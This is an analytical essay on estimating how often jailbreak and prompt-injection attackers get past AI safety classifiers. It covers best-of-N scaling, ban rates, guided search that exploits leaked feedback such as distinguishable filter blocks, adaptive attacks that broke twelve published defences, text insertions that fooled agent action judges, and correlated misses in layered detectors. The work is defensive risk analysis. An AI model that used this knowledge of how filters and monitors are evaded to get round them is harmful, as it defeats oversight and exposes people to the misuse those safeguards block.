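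A power law fails in the opposite direction if some goals are unbreakable, perhaps because a fixed rule blocks them. Success then levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues give a version of their formula for this case. But 100 attempts usually can't distinguish a goal with a success rate of zero from one with a rate of one in 10,000, because all 100 attempts on the second will also fail 99% of the time. The two possibilities give similar forecasts for 1,000 attempts and very different ones for a million. The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' tests of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, and the other three tended to have too many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%.

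Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent rises with the number of attempts. In his statistical model, this happens because the logarithm of the success rate is roughly normally distributed across requests, which puts fewer requests near a success rate of zero than any power law does. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the five language models he studied, the fitted values imply an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and about 1.5 at 10,000. Extrapolating from the early exponent would therefore underestimate the attacker's later success.

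Earlier work shows some signs of this. Feng and colleagues' remaining errors were more often underestimates. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the result at the full budget with an average error of 4.6 points, but their forecasts were consistently too low for models on which attacks ended with high success rates. Neither pattern proves that Biroli is right, since the fitting methods or the judges could also be responsible. His preprint covers only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of his experiments added noise to a model's internal representation of the request, which a customer of a commercial service can't do, but he found the same structure with altered text.

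The disagreement between the two distributions matters little for a tenfold extrapolation, but it grows quickly beyond that. An analyst who has to extrapolate further can fit both and report the range of forecasts.

The exponent also depends on the test set as much as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to report striking patterns. The difficulty of an attacker's real goals may be spread differently. Adding a separate classifier would probably change the exponent too. In a post with the same title as their paper, the *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* researchers expected classifiers on inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly. An exponent measured on a model without a classifier is therefore a poor guide to the exponent once one is added.

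### Forecasting the worst of many requests

An operator may care more about 100,000 customers who each word a request differently than about one attacker who tries a goal 10,000 times. A test of 1,000 wordings probably won't include the most dangerous of those 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the most dangerous few wordings in the test to estimate how dangerous that one is likely to be.

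One method first measures each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A pass-or-fail test could treat two requests alike because neither produced the behaviour, even if their probabilities were one in a thousand and one in a billion. The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, suggests that the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits that line to the ten scores and extends it to larger numbers of requests.

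Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the worst in 1,000 has 10^(−4). The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The 1,000 tested requests might never have produced a harmful answer, even though the worst request in 100,000 is forecast to produce one about once in 60 attempts.

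Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

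An error of a factor of ten is large for many purposes, but a forecast with that error can still distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed on more than half of attempts.

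The forecast is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual request in the sample can shift it considerably. The largest extrapolation in the study was about a thousandfold, while a popular service may receive billions of requests. Like Jawad and colleagues' guarantee, the forecast holds only while requests come from the same distribution as the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

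### Successes that do not repeat

A goal counts towards ASR@N after a single success, and many successes are due to chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

How much a prompt's unreliability helps the defender depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who wanted only one answer already has it. If the prompt has an independent 20% chance of working on each try, a friend who receives it has an 89% chance of success within ten tries, compared with about 1% if each try had a 0.1% chance. Unreliability is a serious obstacle only when the attacker can't retry. The probability of ten successes in a row is about one in ten million, but an attacker with unlimited retries needs an average of about 50 attempts to get ten successes.

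In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attack methods on five open-weight models, using two automated judges. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict several times in a row. Requiring ten consecutive harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

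Their formula for success on all k attempts is the average of p^k across prompts, so the result again depends on how much p varies between prompts. If half the prompts always work and the other half never do, the success rate is 50% for any k. If every prompt works half the time, the rate is 50% for one attempt but about 0.1% for ten in a row.

The drop in success rate that Monteuuis and colleagues measured comes from randomness in the judge's verdicts, though. When they removed that randomness, the success rate was the same for ten verdicts as for one. The result is therefore good evidence that relying on a single verdict from a random judge overstates the success rate, but weak evidence that attackers can't reuse what they find. Ten verdicts also don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Some of the study's comparisons used only ten prompts, and it included no commercial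 models.

### Account bans

The calculations so far let the attacker continue indefinitely, but an operator can close an account that keeps sending harmful requests. Feng and colleagues' model leaves this out. Suppose each blocked attempt brings a ban with probability b. An attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends in a ban with probability (1 − p) × b, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. Only the first two outcomes end the search, so the chance that it ends in success is:

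success before a ban = p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of evading the classifier (p) and a 2% chance of getting the attacker banned (b), the attacker has a 4.8% chance of succeeding before being banned. The search lasts about 48 attempts on average. Without bans, the same attacker would eventually succeed if they kept trying.

An attacker who can open new accounts gets a fresh 4.8% chance with each one. If s is the chance of success on one account, the chance over m accounts is 1 − (1 − s)^m:

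| Chance of a ban per blocked attempt | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8% | 39% | 99% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

In the last row, every account gets exactly one attempt, so the figures match the simple formula with the number of accounts in place of the number of attempts.

With bans, the attacker still needs 1,000 attempts on average, but must spread them over an average of about 21 accounts at b = 2%. How much this deters attackers depends on what an account costs. At $20 each, the accounts would cost about $420. They would have to cost about $1,400 each to use up the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice attackers. Bans therefore add little protection when accounts are free and need only an email address, but requiring a verified identity may limit most people to a single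 account. Operators can also link new accounts to old ones through payment details or devices, which raises b for an attacker who returns.

The table assumes a goal with a 0.1% success rate. If the success rate is instead drawn from Beta(0.2, 199.8), which also has a mean of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success with 100 accounts at b = 2% is about 48%, not 99%. The accounts allow roughly 5,000 attempts in total, but new accounts don't raise the success rate of a hard goal.

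Raising b also leads to more wrongful bans, because classifiers sometimes block harmless users. The fictional service in the first example blocked 5,000 harmless requests a month. If 2% of blocks led to a ban, those requests would cause about 100 wrongful bans a month, and at 50% they would cause 2,500. An operator can reduce the number by waiting for several blocks on one account, but this also gives attackers more attempts. If the ban comes after 50 blocks, an attacker with p = 0.1% has a 4.9% chance of succeeding first, almost the same as when each block has a 2% chance of leading to a ban.

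Bans are much less effective against people who copy a successful prompt. With a 20% chance of success per attempt and b = 2%, a person succeeds before being banned about 93% of the time.

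## Allowing for an attacker who learns from each attempt

The calculations for repeated attempts and account bans assume blind search. In guided search, the attacker uses earlier results to choose the next attempt, which can reduce the number of attempts needed by several orders of magnitude. The size of the reduction depends on how much each result reveals.

### What feedback is worth

Suppose a lock has six dials of ten digits each. Someone who tries random combinations needs a million attempts on average to open it. If each dial clicks at the right digit, they can solve the dials one at a time, which takes an average of ten random tries per dial, or about 60 in total. Their chance of opening the lock within 100 attempts rises from one in 10,000 to 94%.

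More generally, suppose an attempt has a chance p of success, and that success consists of k equally hard stages. If the attacker can see each stage completed and keep that progress, each stage has a chance of p^(1/k) and the average number of attempts is:

attempts = k / p^(1/k)

For a chance of one in a million, this gives:

| Visible stages | Chance at each stage | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
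| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | 60 |

Most of the saving in attempts comes from the first intermediate signal. An AI service can give such a signal by accident, for example if it responds differently when a filter blocks the request than when the model itself refuses. At the 2% ban rate used earlier, an attacker would lose about one account in a search of 60 attempts. But if every failure looks the same and the attacker has no help from outside the service, guided search is no better than blind search.

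### Testers use the same idea

Engineers who test for rare failures have a similar problem, since a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs is unlikely to turn up in a random test. Multilevel splitting, a method that dates from 1951, breaks the rare failure into a chain of common events. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied it to neural networks. It needs a score that rises as the network gets closer to failing and reaches zero when it fails. The method then has four steps:

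1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and score them.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the new level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and change each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If a tenth survives each of six rounds, the estimated failure rate is one in a million.

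Webb and colleagues tried splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 safety properties, 172 were known to have violations. Random sampling with ten billion inputs per property found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, and a typical run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for random sampling.

Splitting still takes far more than 60 attempts. At these settings, each input takes 1,000 small steps per round, so a round needs about ten million evaluations. Unlike an attacker, who can stop at the first success, a tester needs many near-failures to estimate a rate.

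The estimate is still an average over whatever distribution the tester chose. Webb and colleagues caution that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. Their method stops when its estimate of the failure probability falls below a set minimum, so it can miss a failure that an attacker would find.

Guidance can also come from a different system. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018) looked for starting conditions under which a simulated car would crash or a simulated human figure would fall over. The finished controllers failed too rarely to provide enough training data, so the researchers trained a predictor on failures of earlier, less reliable versions. Random testing needed a median of 1,000 episodes to find a crash and 110,000 to find a fall, while search guided by the predictor needed 5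 and 33. Testers can also estimate the ordinary failure rate from these harder cases by giving each failure less weight the more the predictor favoured it.

This approach works only if the weaker versions fail in ways related to how the final version fails. If they do, an attacker could do much of the learning on an older or openly available system, and the target's operator would see only the last few attempts.

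### Evasion as a game and as a series of queries

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early theory of evasion, treats spam filtering as a game in which the spammer alters messages to get through and the designer anticipates the alterations. The paper derives a classifier that is optimal against the spammer's optimal strategy. In its spam experiments, this classifier greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way. However, it is optimal only against the spammer in the model, and a real spammer with different costs or aims might do better against it.

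The model also assumes that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called this unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about an unknown classifier to evade it. The attacker has an ideal message in mind, and Lowd and Meek score an evasion by how far its features are from that ideal. They gave efficient algorithms for attacking linear classifiers, which add up weights for features such as words and block anything above a threshold, and demonstrated them on real spam data.

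Yes-or-no answers can be enough to find a classifier's boundary. Suppose an attacker has one input that the classifier blocks and one that it passes, with a continuous range of inputs between them. Each test of the midpoint halves the interval containing the boundary, so 20 queries locate it to within a millionth of the original distance. If the boundary is flat, the number of these searches needed to map it grows only in proportion to the number of features. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so results for linear classifiers can't be used to estimate how many queries a language model's safeguards would withstand.

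### Why a rare error can be close

Even when an image classifier has a low error rate, an attacker can often cause an error without changing the input much. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start with a correctly classified picture and add Gaussian noise, which changes each of the picture's n numbers by an independent random amount with standard deviation s.

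Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single normal variable with standard deviation s. The classifier makes an error when that variable exceeds d, so the error rate is m = Φ(−d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for d gives:

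d = −s × Φ⁻¹(m)

The spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV returns Φ⁻¹. The total length of the noise is about s × √n, or about 387s for a colour image 224 pixels square, which has about 150,000 numbers.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33s | 166 |
| 0.1% | 3.09s | 125 |
| One in a million | 4.75s | 81 |

An attacker can put the whole change to an input into the one direction that leads to an error, rather than spreading it over all 150,000 directions as random noise does. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance the attacker must move the input to cause an error.

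Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues reported that for most images in two standard collections, the nearest error they could find was at roughly the predicted distance. When noise was added to one photograph of a panda, a particular error occurred 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found it at 0.189. Another attack, which was allowed to cause any wrong label, found an error at 0.024.

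The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers boundaries of any shape. If the error rate in noise is m, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within the distance d of an error. The theorem applies to the noisy pictures, not to the clean original, so it doesn't rule out a classifier whose clean inputs are all far from any error. Ford and colleagues found one partial exception, a handwritten-digit classifier that resisted small adversarial changes better than usual but did no better in noise.

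An attacker who has to submit realistic pictures may have fewer errors to choose from. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a controlled image problem with training that approximated unlimited data. Attacks still found errors almost everywhere, and these were often obvious. When they restricted the attacks to images that belonged to the problem, 90% of those errors disappeared. Most of the rest were close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images hard to classify.

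The distance formula doesn't carry over directly to text. Words change in whole steps, so an attacker can't move a short distance in exactly the right direction, and text has no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise. Distance is also hard to define, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers also don't have to stay near any particular starting text. Still, the image results are a reason not to treat a low miss rate on randomly altered requests as evidence about the miss rate on carefully chosen ones.

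### Adding a margin to the miss rate

For text, an analyst can allow for the attacker by adding a margin to the measured miss rate. In *What Can Be Enforced*, Ray (2026) derives such a rule for AI agents that use tools to send email or move money, where an automated judge checks each action before the agent takes it. To keep the expected share of unsafe episodes below a target δ, the operator sets the judge's threshold so that it misses at most δ/H of violations, where H is the number of actions in an episode.

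The attacker then alters what the judge sees, within some limit on the amount of inserted text, without changing the action itself. The margin η is the largest increase in the miss rate that any permitted alteration can cause at any threshold. Ray proves that:

expected share of unsafe episodes ≤ δ + H × η

Suppose the target is for at most 5% of episodes to be unsafe, and each episode has 20 actions. The judge can then miss at most 0.25% of violations. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by one percentage point, to 1.25%, the bound on unsafe episodes rises from 5% to 25%.

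The operator can restore the original target by calibrating the judge to miss at most a fraction δ/H − η of violations. With a margin η of 0.1 percentage points, the judge in this example could miss no more than 0.15% of violations. If the margin is 0.25 points or more, this correction is impossible.

The margin is hard to verify because the operator needs an upper limit that holds for every permitted alteration at every threshold, and an attack can only supply a lower limit. When Ray inserted one fixed text of 16 tokens (words or parts of words), chosen in advance, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. A margin of 20 points would push the bound in the example above 100%, making it useless. But Ray used only 35 violations and a single threshold, so the experiment doesn't establish how much worse a properly calibrated judge would do.

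Stricter calibration also blocks more harmless actions. In a test without an attacker, Ray calibrated one of the better judges to a target miss rate of 10%. The judge missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. At a target of 5%, all 23 judges in that test blocked everything.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 tasks both with and without a judge. An attack succeeded only without the judge in 34 tasks, and only with the judge in five. Two systems whose judges have identical error rates can carry different risks, because one agent may stop after a block while the other proposes a new violation. An analyst has to run the agent with blocking on to measure this effect.

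### Adaptive attacks on published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Such papers usually test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks or general-purpose automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and used the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones.

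| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one of the trained models, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Against two of the defences that add instructions, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from as low as 1% to above 95%.

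One of the automated methods ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. The researchers also held a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and the more than 500 participants together beat every challenge. On a subset of these challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The participants' 100% success rate counts a challenge as beaten if anyone in the group beat it, so it overstates what one person could do.

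Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a judge's false alarms can't explain the high rates. But they tested whether each defence would break, not how much effort that would take, and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. The automated attack on the detectors also received each detector's confidence score, which an operator could hide. The success rates therefore apply to a well-equipped attacker. The researchers expect detectors to stop some less sophisticated attackers.

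If the 12 were a random sample of published defences, the exact binomial lower bound on the share that fail in this way would be 78%. Nasr and colleagues chose them to cover a range of techniques, so the bound is only a rough guide.

*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) compares guided and blind search for image classifier errors, with 650 queries per search. Its method, ATLAS, builds a model of where a classifier makes errors and uses it to choose the next images to test. Each search looked for images of one class that the classifier would assign to another, specified class. The study compared ATLAS with three other guided methods and with blind sampling, using 20 pairs of classes per classifier.

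| Classifier | Pairs broken by blind search | Pairs broken by guided methods | Errors found per 650 queries, blind | Errors found per 650 queries, ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 26% | 75–100% | 1.2 | 174 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), trained to resist attacks | 85% | 95–100% | 11 | 203 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs), trained to resist attacks | 55% | 85–100% | 15 | 115 |

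On the digits, about 0.2% of blind queries produced an error, compared with 27% of ATLAS queries. An analyst who used the blind rate as the attacker's chance of success per attempt would underestimate that chance by a factor of about 145.

The average number of queries before the first success can be misleading here because it includes only the pairs on which a method succeeded. On ImageNet, blind search looks faster, with an average of 25 queries compared with 98 to 162 for the guided methods, but it never succeeded on 45% of the pairs.

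All these searches had access to the classifier's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. The study also used generated images and took the class each image was meant to show as its true label, so some of the errors may involve images that a person would also find ambiguous.

### Less feedback, delay, randomness and retraining

Operators can respond by revealing less about why an attempt failed. This takes little effort, but they have to hide nearly all of that information to make a large difference. In the example with six stages, hiding the boundary between two of them raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 60 to only 140. Even if the attacker can see only whether an attempt passed the midpoint, the average is still just 2,000.

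Nasr and colleagues come closest to measuring how much secrecy helps. They tested a defence that relies on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt. Their attack succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence and in 95% with it, so secrecy helped a little. They also report that people succeeded with limited information and feedback, although competition participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions. None of these experiments compared the same attack with and without access to scores, so the benefit of hiding scores remains uncertain.

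None of these experiments tested delayed feedback, so the argument for it relies on calculation. If each result took a day to arrive, an attacker making one attempt at a time would need about 60 days to complete the six-stage search. An attacker with many accounts could send 44 attempts at once and have a 99% chance of completing a stage each day. The search would then take about a week but use more than 260 attempts. Delay therefore helps most when the operator can link accounts and uses the extra time to look for a search in progress. It is impractical for a chat service, where users expect an immediate answer and the answer itself is the feedback.

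Randomness makes each result less reliable, so an attacker has to repeat attempts to find out whether a change helped. By the usual statistical standards, the attacker needs roughly 200 tries of each version to tell a 10% chance of passing from a 20% chance. If each of the 60 attempts needed 200 repeats, the search would take 12,000 attempts, which is a real obstacle but still far below a million.

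The experimental evidence for randomness as a defence is poor. Ford and colleagues list several published image defences that later work found ineffective, including one that randomly resized and padded each picture. These defences made errors harder for standard attacks to find without making the classifier more robust. Ford and colleagues found that the defences also didn't reduce errors on images with added Gaussian noise, and they suggest testing new defences on such images as a quick check.

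Retraining on the failures that testers find has better support, but its success depends on how the operator does it. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that had been trained on previously generated attacks, and all three failed almost completely. They point out that the same approach had failed for images. There, only training that searched for new attacks along the way produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in the search. Ford and colleagues tested an image classifier trained in this way and found that its errors were farther from the original images and less common in noise. However, its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast was 55%, compared with 85% for the ordinary classifier.

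Training against one kind of attack may also leave a classifier open to others. Such training usually covers slightly altered copies of existing pictures, but ATLAS used images from a generator. It succeeded on every pair of classes against both classifiers trained to resist attacks.

Once the operator has retrained the classifier on the successful attacks, a low miss rate on those attacks is no longer a fair estimate of the miss rate on new ones. A new estimate requires another adaptive search by testers who know what the operator changed.

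## Combining several detectors without assuming independence

Operators often put a second detector behind the first, so that a harmful input has to get past both. If each detector misses 1% of harmful inputs and their errors are independent, together they miss 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. Of 10,000 harmful inputs, one would then get through, instead of the 100 that would get past a single detector. But with the same two miss rates, all 100 would get through if both detectors missed the same inputs, and none would if they never missed the same one. The risk depends on the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful inputs that every detector misses.

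### When both detectors find the same inputs hard

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately in the hope that the programs will not fail together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why failures coincide even if the teams never communicate, and the same argument applies to detectors.

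Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all the detectors that developers might build for the job that would miss it. Two detectors picked at random both miss that input with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all harmful inputs gives:

joint miss rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the detectors' individual miss rates, which would be the joint miss rate if their misses were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it raises the joint miss rate above this product.

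Suppose difficulty follows Beta(0.1, 9.9), from the family of distributions used earlier for the success rates of goals. Its mean is 1% and its variance is 0.0009, or 0.09%. The joint miss rate is therefore 0.01% + 0.09% = 0.1%, ten times the product. A miss by the first detector is evidence that the input is hard, so the second misses 10% of what reaches it, not 1%. Each further detector helps less:

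| Detectors in sequence | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses with Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Share that the last detector misses of what reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5,700 | 18% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 82,000 | 29% |

Eckhardt and Lee studied groups of programs that decide by majority vote. In one of their examples, a single program fails on one input in 5,000. If the programs failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes 17. They had little data on how difficult real inputs are, so they made up the difficulty distribution for this example.

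Majority voting, unlike blocking on any flag, can also increase the chance of missing an input that most detectors miss. If 60% of possible detectors miss an input, a majority vote of three chosen at random will miss it 65% of the time, and adding more voters brings the figure closer to 100%.

Blocking an input when any detector flags it can also raise the false positive rate. Two detectors that each flag 0.5% of harmless inputs together flag between 0.5% and 1% of them. If the operator raises both thresholds to compensate, each detector misses more attacks. A fair comparison is between the pair and a single detector with the same total false positive rate.

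### When the detectors find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version to come from a different method of development, with its own pattern of difficulty. For detectors A and B with average miss rates m_A and m_B, the formula becomes:

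joint miss rate = m_A × m_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easier for B. When the covariance is negative, both detectors miss the same input less often than they would if their misses were independent.

For example, suppose detector A misses 10% of the requests in one tenth of all harmful inputs, perhaps those in rare languages, and catches everything else. Its overall miss rate is 1%. Detector B also misses 1% overall, but its misses could fall in different places. (Within each kind of input, the table assumes that the two detectors miss independently.)

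| Where B's misses fall | Joint miss rate over all inputs | Joint miss rate if attackers send only what A finds hard |
|---|---|---|
| In the same tenth as A's | 0.1% | 1% |
| Evenly over all inputs | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| In a different tenth | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the joint miss rate equals the product of the detectors' miss rates, but attackers who find A's weak spot raise the joint rate tenfold. Independence over the test set therefore doesn't protect against attackers who choose their inputs.

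The case in the last row may be hard to achieve in practice. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found a positive correlation in data from one experiment and a negative one in data from another, but the negative case was rather contrived.

Even if the covariance is positive, two versions built by different methods should on average fail together less often than two built by the same method, as long as the methods are equally good. If they aren't, using different methods can raise the joint miss rate. Suppose A's difficulty follows the Beta distribution above, and B misses 20% of attacks regardless of how difficult they are for A. Their errors are independent, but their joint miss rate is 0.2%, twice that of two separately built detectors of A's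 kind.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 acceptance tests to be included. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

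Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened about 127 times. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

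Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Studying at the same university didn't explain the overlap, since each of the common faults that the researchers first analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

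Having three programs vote still cut the average failure rate to 0.004%, less than a tenth of the rate for a single program. But if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. Reliability also varied a lot, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students blamed the result on casual classroom programming, inadequate testing and the small scale of the problem. They cited a study at their own university in which six programs, each written in a different language, shared very few faults. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

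In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. They found no evidence in the published papers that the rival study had tested independence. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs. By their account, it reached the same conclusion as theirs, even though one of the critics had worked on it.

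The critics offered no measurements that supported independence, though they may have been right that stricter methods would reduce coincident failures. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for this one problem. The question is practical again because language models have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Versions written by the same model could well share more weaknesses than versions written by students at two universities, although the experiment can't show that.

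### Layered safeguards for language models

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten jailbreak attacks on seven language models with six filters. All six filters screened requests, and five also screened answers. The researchers used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic.

Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one of the six filters, but this is limited evidence because one of them, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request. The results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a filter, are more informative. In most combinations of attack and model, fewer than 5% of attempts got past both of its checks. It also flagged 14% of the harmless requests, though these covered sensitive topics and were therefore harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

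Some attacks that evaded detection often failed to produce a harmful answer. The table shows three attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, with OpenAI's moderation filter checking both requests and answers. An attempt succeeds only if it evades the filter and produces a harmful answer, so an attack's success rate cannot exceed its evasion rate or its harmful-answer rate, whichever is lower.

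| Attack | Harmful answers without a filter | Attempts that passed both checks | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| CodeChameleon | 12% | 81% | 12% |
| ReNeLLM | 85% | 35% | 35% |

The first attack almost always worked on the model alone, but the filter caught every attempt. The second usually evaded the filter but rarely got a harmful answer from the model. The third did fairly well at both. True success rates may be well below these upper bounds, because the check on answers also passes refusals.

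The two checks often missed the same attempts. When another attack targeted the open-weight model Mistral-7B, OpenAI's filter missed 27% of the requests and 22% of the answers. If these misses were independent, about 6% of attempts would have passed both checks, but 18% did. Some overlap is unsurprising because the same filter checked two texts about the same subject.

### Why a useful answer is harder to get than an evasion

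An attacker needs several things to go right in the same attempt, and multiplying their chances is legitimate if each one is conditional on those before it:

chance of a useful answer = P(request passes) × P(model complies, given that the request passed) × P(answer passes, given compliance) × P(answer is useful, given that it passed)

If these chances are 20%, 30%, 25% and 40%, only 0.6% of attempts succeed, even though no single stage is strong. The formula doesn't assume the stages are independent, as long as the analyst measures each chance on the attempts that got through the previous stage.

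The requirements also conflict. A heavier disguise makes a request harder for the filter to recognise, but can also make it harder for the model to understand. An answer detailed enough to help the attacker gives the second check more to recognise. Souly and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable fits this pattern. The inputs that are hardest for the filter may be the ones on which the model performs worst, which is a reason to expect the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller showed to be possible.

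How much this helps depends on the gap in capability between the filter and the model. A strong model may be able to interpret a disguised request that a small filter can't, in which case the attacker loses little by using the disguise. The defender also loses part of the advantage if the service reveals which layer stopped an attempt, because the attacker can then work on each layer separately.

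Xin and colleagues had a limited query budget, and most of their attacks were not designed to evade filters. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how a pipeline would perform against an attacker who studies all of it. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues report that an attack fitted to a pipeline's layers succeeded in most cases, although the same pipeline had completely stopped a standard attack.

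### Measuring joint misses

To estimate a joint miss rate, an analyst runs every detector on the same harmful inputs and records each verdict separately. In normal operation, processing stops at the first block, so the analyst can't see what the later detectors would have done. The test therefore has to let blocked requests continue through the remaining detectors, in a closed environment.

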